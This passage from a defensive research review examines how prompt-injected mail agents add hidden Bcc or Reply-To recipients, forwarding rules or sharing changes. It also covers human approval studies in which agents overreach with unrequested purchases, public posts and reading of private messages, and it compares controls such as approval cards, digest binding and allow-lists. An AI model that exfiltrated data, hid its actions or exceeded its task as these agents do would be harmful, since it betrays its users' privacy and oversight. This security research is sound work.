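| Calendar guests | None | Participants | None |
| Sharing permissions | None | Person and level of access | None |
| Forwarding rules | None | None | None |
| Document metadata | None | None | None |

None of the three columns covers reply addresses, forwarding rules or document metadata. AgentDojo has the tools needed to test calendar guests and sharing permissions, but the published results don't report those fields separately. The omission of forwarding rules is the most surprising, since criminals already use mailbox rules after breaking into accounts.

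A low attack rate on an existing benchmark is therefore weak evidence that these fields are safe. Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to nine prompt injection benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the range of attacks. Even combined, the benchmarks had no test case for 13% of the possible pairs of categories. They then generated variants of 40 cases from AgentDojo's office account, and some exposed successful attacks that the original cases had missed. The same approach could produce cases with an added guest or a wider sharing permission. Testing reply addresses or forwarding rules would first require adding tools for them to AgentDojo.

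## Studies with human reviewers

In the tests with software reviewers, language models refused every email with an added recipient once a card displayed the address. People did much worse in the closest comparable study, where volunteers approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests even though they could see the exact arguments of each proposed call. That test was harder because many of those requests had nothing wrong in their arguments, so the figure probably overstates how often people would miss a hidden recipient.

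### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens, so 20 people used each screen. After two practice rounds, every volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Six of the 12 requests were harmless, and six broke a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some took 12 steps.

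The first screen had only a short description of the pending action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's policy (what the user had originally allowed and forbidden) and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third, organised by consequence. In the earlier auditor example, this screen had a sentence above the buttons saying that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to compare this with the user's restriction, which appeared word for word at the top, because the screen didn't label it a violation.

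| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| Policy and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

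The relevant comparison for hidden fields is between the first two screens. A short description can leave out a blind copy, as the agent's summary of the email to the boss did, while the exact arguments include it. The log on the third screen mainly helps with a different problem, because reviewers don't need the agent's history to see a second address.

Volunteers took about 7 seconds longer per decision when the arguments were added. For someone who approves 20 actions a day, that is a little over two extra minutes. Approval of harmless requests fell from 110 of 120 to 108, a change too small to mean much. Adding the policy and log then took another 15 seconds and lowered unsafe approvals by about as much as the arguments had, so the arguments were the more time-efficient improvement.

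The size of that improvement is uncertain. The volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description and 52 with the arguments. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% range from 24 percentage points fewer approvals to 1 point more. The true range is wider because each person made several decisions. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory. They calculated an interval only for the last two screens, where the adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

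### Violations in the arguments and violations in the history

Reviewers who could read the arguments failed to stop more than four in ten unsafe requests, probably mainly because some violations were cumulative and could be recognized only from earlier steps. The study also included local violations, which are visible in the call itself, as an added recipient or an open link would be.

If an agent asks to share a file with an outsider, the call includes the outsider's address, but if it asks to move the file into a folder that an outsider can already open, the call may contain only the file and the folder. A reviewer would have to know who has access to the folder to recognize that the move shares the file.

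Of the 120 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens, 80 were cumulative violations and 40 were local. The first two screens presumably had the same mix, but Hossain and colleagues don't break down their results by type of violation. The 52 unsafe approvals on the arguments screen (43.3%) could all have been cumulative violations, or they could have included all 40 local ones. Reviewers could therefore have spotted every hidden recipient or none.

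If the arguments helped only with local violations, the 14 fewer approvals would mean that the approval rate for those 40 requests fell by 35 percentage points. But the reviewers must also have found some cumulative violations suspicious. Even if all 52 approvals were for cumulative violations, the reviewers refused the other 28 of 80, or 35%, compared with 10% of harmless requests. Perhaps a file name or a sensitive kind of data alerted them in some cases.

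The results for the last two screens are more informative about local violations. Reviewers approved 10 of 40 with the log and 7 of 40 when the facts were organised by consequence. The best available estimate of how often people approve something visibly wrong in a call is therefore between about one in six and one in four. This estimate covers local violations of every type, not just recipients, and those screens showed far more than a typical email card. The reviewers were also judging somebody else's request, whereas a user who has just asked for an email to the boss should find it easier to recognise a second address as unwanted.

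Organising the facts by consequence also seemed to help with cumulative violations, where approvals fell from 29 of 80 to 22. It didn't help when the violation depended on several linked steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests on each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a chain of files.

The sentence about consequences was always correct in the study. In a real product, a monitor would have to infer the consequences by recording which files the agent read before it wrote each new one, and assuming the new file might contain material from any of them. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, it caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. If the monitor missed a violation, the reviewer might read a reassuring but incomplete sentence. Nobody in the study faced that situation, and the researchers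 recommend testing it next.

### Approving actions that nobody requested

A person can also read an accurate description of an unrequested action and approve it anyway. Yan (2026) examined this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day, with no attacker involved. Eleven of the agent's 18 proposed actions were part of its assigned tasks, such as replying to a dinner invitation and booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip and reading private messages.

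Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only on actions that a language model passed to them. The model let 8 of the 18 actions run and passed on the other 10, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each category they chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

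The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%. Those who decided on every action blocked 60%, and those who had the model's help blocked 54%. After adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action and 14.5 points less than those who had the model's help. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The results didn't support Yan's preregistered directional hypotheses.

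Participants who set rules chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they saw. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the same seven overreach actions, and those assisted by the model approved 46.1%. In the group with rules, 148 overreach actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval.

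Yan didn't ask participants why writing rules made them more willing to approve. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Recruitment may also have affected the comparison, because Yan later added participants only to the group with rules. The first 94 participants, assigned at random, showed a similar pattern, though only 16 of them wrote rules.

The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the time saved was not statistically reliable. The total time, including writing the rules, was 129 seconds instead of 142. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

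These approval rates don't transfer easily to hidden fields. Some participants may have welcomed travel insurance they hadn't requested, and at least 84% of each group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Only 21% of the people who decided on every action approved the public post, which may be the closest of the seven to sending information to a stranger. The user gains nothing from an outsider in the Bcc field, so people who notice one should be more likely to refuse.

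But refusing would also be more trouble for them. Yan's participants could turn down the lounge pass without affecting the rest of the trip. Someone who rejects the email to the boss because of a blind copy has to correct it or ask the agent to try again before the boss gets the report. Some people in a hurry might decide that the extra address is probably there for a reason.

### Noticing a compromised agent

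The largest of these studies had no approval step for email. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) paid 303 people to work with compromised agents and did not tell them beforehand that the tasks contained attacks. Each person completed three of nine scenarios. In the email scenario, a planted message led the agent to collect personal information from other emails, send it to the attacker in a reply, and delete the evidence. The researchers later asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

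Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Among those who saw a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. With a reminder beside every response, 20.0% noticed something. With an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% identified the attack.

The alert helped much less with email than with cover letters. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.3% to 15% in the email task and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of checking, since it is easier to inspect a letter than to verify that an email is authentic. This suggests that an approval screen should do more than warn that an email looks suspicious. Displaying the unexpected address would leave the reviewer with much less to check.

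The exact percentages may be unreliable because the paper gives conflicting group sizes. Its text describes groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. It also reports that 85 people (28% of all participants) noticed an attack, about twice as many as the group percentages imply. The 8.6% may be a share of completed tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of participants. The ranking of the three warnings is probably more reliable than the percentages.

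In the email scenario, the agent acted without asking and then removed the traces, so participants had little to notice. An approval card would at least show them the recipient, so a low rate of noticing does not mean that people would approve the same email.

Li and colleagues report that some participants checked the first few things the agent did and trusted the rest if those looked right. Someone who reviews an approval card the same way might read the To line, recognise the boss and never reach Bcc or Reply-To.

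People also overlook problems in the part of a message they do read. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to draft a message or post and then compare it with an agent's version that revealed sensitive information. Nearly half preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. The survey had not mentioned privacy at that point. Participants later rated the disclosures, and the researchers used those ratings to measure harmful disclosure. It rose from 15.7% in the participants' drafts to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how people who liked both versions were counted. The study had no attacker and no hidden field, but it suggests that displaying information doesn't ensure that people consider who will receive it.

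In a much smaller study, *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 people reviewed software instruction files for clarity, and none recognised the planted instructions as suspicious. The files were written for an agent to read, and the reviewers had no action to approve.

### No direct test of a hidden recipient

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that planted a Bcc, a Reply-To or a sharing change in an action and measured how many people approved it. The search may have missed such a test, or a broader study may have included one. Hossain and colleagues don't list their scenarios, so one of their local violations could have been an added recipient. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested 16 people on tasks in which the agent exceeded an earlier permission. Some of those tasks involved communication tools and might have included a changed recipient.

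Reports of real incidents can't easily fill the gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented failures involving AI agents and found that reports rarely record approval requirements consistently. When an agent has sent something it shouldn't have, the report may not show whether anyone saw an approval screen first.

A direct test would need far fewer attacks than the existing studies used. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so their volunteers had good reason to stay alert. An ordinary user might approve hundreds of harmless emails before seeing a bad one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The volunteers who saw only a short description approved 91.7% of harmless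 requests, so a careful person whose requests were almost all harmless could easily reach 93%.

Other findings also suggest that people pay little attention. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were more careful when a request was risky, unexpected or in an unfamiliar setting. The email to the boss is none of these, because the user asked for it and is waiting to send it.

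Most of the materials for directly testing whether people notice hidden recipients already exist. Kodathala and colleagues have two approval screens for an email with a planted Bcc, and researchers could show both to people instead of language models. Yan's simulated day includes a meeting invitation to a colleague, and researchers could add a guest nobody requested. If that were the only bad request in a long series of harmless ones, they could estimate how often people catch a hidden recipient during ordinary work.

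## Controls on recipients, sharing and forwarding

Without a direct test of how often people notice a hidden recipient, designers of mail agents have to guess how well an approval screen will protect users. They can show the user every field that matters, leave risky fields out of the agent's tools, have software enforce fixed rules without asking the user, or combine all three.

### Showing every consequential field

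The best argument for showing everything is that only the user knows whether an unusual recipient belongs on an email. For example, they may have a good reason to blind-copy a lawyer they hired yesterday. A rule written last month could block that email, but a complete approval card lets the user check the recipient and send it.

The trusted card that Kodathala and colleagues built follows several rules that matter for hidden fields:

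- The title lists every recipient, whichever argument contains the address, so a blind-copied outsider appears next to the boss.
- The software checks each recipient separately to see whether the address is new, and flags it if so.
- The agent's explanation sits in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
- Argument names chosen by the agent appear only in their own part of the card, with a prefix, so the agent can't label an address "Verified".
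- The card makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a warning and a button to expand them. This prevents an agent from pushing an argument off the screen with blank characters.
- Each tool has a fixed list of arguments, and the software refuses a call that contains any other.

The last rule guards against a title that omits recipients. If a tool accepted an argument called "archive" that the card's software had no record of, the software couldn't identify the recipient in it and would leave that recipient out of the title. A tool with no fixed list always requires approval, and the card includes a note about this.

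A card should also show addresses as well as names. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in the sample card for AP2, Google's protocol for purchases made by agents. The card shows a name the merchant chose, while the signed approval identifies the merchant by ID, so two merchants can look the same to the buyer. An email card that showed only "Anna Berg" would have the same problem.

These rules were written for recipients, accounts, web addresses and file paths. A reply address fits them easily if the developer declares it as a recipient. A file's role or an "anyone with the link" setting isn't an address, so it would appear only in the list of arguments unless the designer gave it its own warning.

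The main objection is that people have to read all this. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers took about seven seconds longer per decision when they also saw the exact arguments, and people tire of being asked. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, Kodathala and colleagues' system asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average, so someone who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would see about 15 cards. The default settings allow only one waiting card per session and lock the agent out after three refusals. This keeps cards from piling up but doesn't make each one quicker to read.

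### Binding an approval to one action

European payment law has required a form of binding for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires a bank that asks for strong authentication of an online payment to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. A code for 80 euros to an electrician therefore can't authorise 800 euros to the electrician or 80 euros to somebody else. The bank may accept each code only once. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, because a payer who sees false details could still authorise the wrong payment.

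An email has more fields that matter than a payment does, so the approval has to cover every argument. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a program outside the agent, called a gateway, standardizes the agent's call and computes a digest, a short string that changes if anything in the call changes. The user's phone signs a challenge that includes the digest. The gateway then executes its own stored copy of the call. If the agent later adds a recipient, the digests differ and the gateway sends nothing.

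Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. It proved that an action can run only if the user approved that action, given three assumptions. The assumptions are that the user decides from the card and not the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the approving device, and that the approval page shows the action the phone signs. When the researchers dropped any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack.

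If the call identifies the attached report by file name, a digest of the call may not cover the file's contents, so someone could edit the file between approval and sending without changing the digest. Including a digest of the file itself would make such an edit detectable.

Binding doesn't check whether a recipient is the right one. If the outsider's address is on the card and the user approves it, binding ensures that the outsider gets the email. Payments have a separate check for wrong payees. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that since October 2025, euro-area payment providers have had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers. It also reports that the EU is close to replacing its payment services law, though most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

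The objection about long cards has also come up in banking. Someone asked the European Banking Authority whether a payer who approves a large batch of payments must be made aware of every payee, since that could be impractical. The EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* says that the code must be linked to every payee, but that the payer need only be able to check the list if they wish. By that standard, a mail program could put the Bcc line behind a click. Listing every recipient in the title is stricter and seems better for this purpose, because a user who suspects nothing has no reason to click.

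### Why standing permissions should fix the recipients

Nobody reviews the later emails that a standing permission covers, so an injected agent can fill in whatever the permission leaves open. Suppose the user approves the report to the boss and ticks a box to allow similar emails. If "similar" means any email sent with the same tool, the agent can blind-copy the outsider on the next report and no approval card will appear. If the permission covers only emails to the boss alone, the added address falls outside it and the user gets a new card.

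Kodathala and colleagues designed permissions that keep every argument at its approved value, except that an amount can vary up to a cap and free text can vary up to a length limit. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. Each permission applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. A weekly report would therefore probably need a new permission each week. In their scripted tests, an approval for the whole session gave no such protection.

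The European Commission's payment rules treat recipients in much the same way. Banks can skip strong authentication for payees on a list the payer created earlier, but must apply it whenever the payer changes the list. They can also skip it for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee.

As an exception, a bank may let through a payment of up to 30 euros to any payee, subject to a limit on the running total or on the number of such payments in a row. Copying this exception for email would be a mistake because a message has no amount to cap. Length is not a good substitute, since two lines containing a password-reset link can do more harm than a 40-page report.

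A standing permission that fixes the recipients has to fix the empty fields too. If the user approved an email with no Bcc, the permission should cover only emails with no Bcc. If the outsider was already on the first card and the user didn't notice, the permission would keep the outsider on every later email, so the card that offers a standing permission is the most important one to read carefully.

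### Removing fields the task does not need

A tool without a Bcc argument protects users even if they never read the approval card. If an injected agent adds a Bcc argument anyway, a gateway that refuses unknown arguments rejects the call, so the user doesn't have to notice the address.

A reply tool might accept only a conversation and the text of the reply, and the mail software would fill in the recipient. A tool for new emails could accept a single To address and have no Cc, Bcc or Reply-To fields. If it accepted several To addresses, the agent could add an outsider, although the person approving the email would see the address. A calendar tool could accept only guests from the company's own domain, and a file tool could give one named person read access, with no option to create a link that anyone can open.

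Even a reply tool lets the original sender choose where the reply goes if it follows the incoming message's Reply-To field, as mail programs normally do. The tool could compare the Reply-To address with the From address and ask the user when they differ.

Developers can also give an agent tools to read and draft email but not to send it, as Nylas recommends. Nylas estimates that these tools are enough for 80% of useful email work, though it gives no data for the figure. It also says a user can delete an injected draft with one click. But the user must first notice something wrong, and a mail program's compose window can also hide the Bcc line. A drafting tool therefore needs the same restrictions as a sending tool.

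Existing products offer some of these controls, but mostly for whole actions. Claude users and ChatGPT administrators can turn off sending, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a way to remove the send tool's Bcc argument while keeping the tool.

The account's permissions may allow actions that the agent has no tool for. OpenAI says its Outlook Email app requests MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, a permission that also covers inbox rules. OpenAI's article doesn't list creating rules among the app's capabilities, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection should have no tool for it. But that limit is in OpenAI's software, and Microsoft would presumably accept a request to create a rule if the app made one.

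Removing the Outlook permission takes some work. OpenAI says administrators can switch off optional permissions, but before switching off a required one, they must disable every action that needs it. Microsoft's consent screen then has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the whole request must be accepted or cancelled.

The main objection to removing fields is that people use them. A firm that blind-copies an archive on client emails can't use a tool with no Bcc. In that case, the mail system could add the archive address from a setting the agent can't change. For rarer uses, a developer could provide a separate tool with every field and require approval each time. But if the ordinary tool is too limited, users may choose the full one for everything, which would bring back the risky fields.

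### Enforcing rules without asking

Software applies a rule equally strictly to every email. The simplest such rule is a recipient allow-list, which names the addresses or domains that the agent may write to. Nylas estimates that most agents used inside a company write to fewer than 20 addresses, so the list would be short. Nylas also suggests limiting how many emails an agent can send, for example to 50 an hour.

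In the same article, Nylas tells developers to check every To, Cc and Bcc address, but its sample code passes only the To list to the checking function. That code would block an outside address in the To field but allow the same address in Bcc. The check should cover every field that can hold an address, including Reply-To, which the article doesn't mention. Allowing whole domains also needs care, because an entry for a public mail provider would admit anyone with an account there.

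#### Forwarding

Microsoft 365 blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses unless an administrator allows it, according to documentation from 2024. Google's default is the opposite. Microsoft's block covers both inbox rules and mailbox forwarding, but not forwarding between colleagues. Administrators can set further limits for particular outside domains, and where two settings conflict, the stricter one usually wins. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes instructions for setting those limits in *Microsoft Exchange Online*.

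Automatic forwarding is on by default in Google Workspace. Administrators can turn it off or restrict it to internal addresses, according to Google's *Let users automatically forward their own Gmail emails*, as it stood in autumn 2026. In a company that has never changed the setting, this control won't stop a browser agent from adding an outside forwarding address.

Blocking outside forwarding doesn't stop rules that delete or hide messages, which is the kind Proofpoint mostly found. An alert whenever someone creates a mail rule would cover both these and forwarding rules. The alert would come after the rule was created, but if the owner acted on it within a day, a forwarding rule would send out at most about a day's messages. Microsoft gives administrators a report of users who forward mail outside, and Google lets them look up forwarded messages in a log, but both help only if somebody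 checks them.

#### File sharing and document metadata

Administrators can also restrict what any user, and so any agent acting for that user, can share. According to Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization*, they can turn off sharing outside the company or limit it to trusted domains. If they limit it to trusted domains, users can't share files with personal accounts. Turning off external sharing also removes outsiders' access to files they could already open, though changes can take up to 24 hours to apply fully.

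Links that anyone can open have their own settings. Google's *Restrict the access users can give to files* says that a tool called Access Checker can offer users the option of opening a file to anyone with the link, but only where external sharing is on. Google's *Set general access sharing options for your organization* explains that administrators can also make new files private to their owner by default, though an agent with a sharing tool could widen access afterwards.

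By default, Google Drive puts an "External" label on files that outsiders can open. Google notes that the label doesn't appear when a file is shared with one of the organization's own groups, even if the group has outside members. An attacker could use this exception, and someone who relied on the label would miss the kind of access that is hardest to see from a list of names.

Software can remove document metadata from attachments, but it has to do so before the user sees the approval card. Otherwise, the file sent will differ from the one the user approved. Removing metadata from every attachment would disrupt some ordinary work, such as sending the other side a contract with tracked changes left in on purpose.

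#### When the allowed recipient is wrong

The strongest argument against fixed rules is that an allowed recipient may still be the wrong one. A company that deals with two competing suppliers will have both on its allow-list, which can't prevent an agent from sending one supplier's prices to the other. Nylas acknowledges that an allow-list also won't catch a hostile message to a valid recipient. Lists go out of date too, and if the system offers to add the address each time it blocks a message, a hurried user is again making the decision.

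A language model can judge cases that a list of known addresses doesn't cover, but it is less reliable. Anthropic warns that the automated check in Claude's Auto mode "can miss risky actions". A fixed rule works better for catching an unknown address in a Bcc field, because it only has to check whether the address is on the list.

### The report to the boss, with a blind copy added

Suppose first that the injected agent adds the outsider to the Bcc argument. A trusted card shows the outsider in its title, and the user can stop the email by reading it and objecting, as all 15 language models did. If the tool has no Bcc argument, the gateway stops the email earlier by refusing the call. An allow-list also stops it if the software checks the Bcc field and the outsider isn't on the list. Binding makes no difference here, because the address was in the call before the user saw it.

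If the agent instead sent the outsider a separate email, a restricted tool would allow it, but the allow-list would block it. Without an allow-list, the user would get a second approval card.

If the agent's call includes no outsider but the tool server adds one afterwards, as postmark-mcp did, neither the card nor an allow-list that checks the agent's call can reveal the outsider. Removing the Bcc argument doesn't help either, because the server writes its own email and can add any field that the mail service accepts.

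Only a check that runs after the malicious server can catch this. A company's outgoing mail server could compare the delivery addresses with the allow-list and hold the email if any address isn't on it. But a tool that uses an outside delivery service, as postmark-mcp did, may bypass the company's server, and the delivery service would then have to apply the rule. Microsoft's and Google's limits on forwarding wouldn't help, because a blind copy is part of an ordinary outgoing email.

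Binding could also catch a recipient added after approval. In one version of the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway issues a short-lived token containing a digest of the approved action, and the service that carries out the action checks the token. If a mail service recomputed the digest from the email it received, an added recipient would cause a mismatch. The experiments used mock services, so this remains a proposal for email. In the ordinary version, the gateway sends the email itself, which removes the outside tool server but requires the company to trust the gateway's code.

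The table assumes that the outsider isn't on any allow-list.

| Control | The agent adds the blind copy | The tool server adds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted card | Stops it if the reviewer reads the card and refuses | Doesn't show it | Measured with language models; no known test with people |
| Binding at the gateway | Stops only changes made after approval | No, if the gateway passes the call to that server | Proof under stated assumptions, and scripted attacks |
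| Binding checked by the mail service | Stops only changes made after approval | Yes | Reasoning |
| Tool with no Bcc argument | Yes, if the software refuses unknown arguments | No | Reasoning |
| Allow-list applied to the agent's call | Yes, if it covers Bcc | No | Reasoning and vendor advice |
| Allow-list applied to outgoing mail | Yes | Yes, if the email passes through that check | Reasoning |
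| Standing permission with fixed recipients | Forces a new card | No | Scripted attacks with simulated reviewers |
| Limits on automatic forwarding | No | No | Product documentation |

The controls on other fields have been tested even less. The companies' documentation describes how the limits on forwarding and file sharing work but doesn't report trials against injected agents. The case for restricted calendar tools, metadata removal and alerts on new rules is based on reasoning about what each field does.
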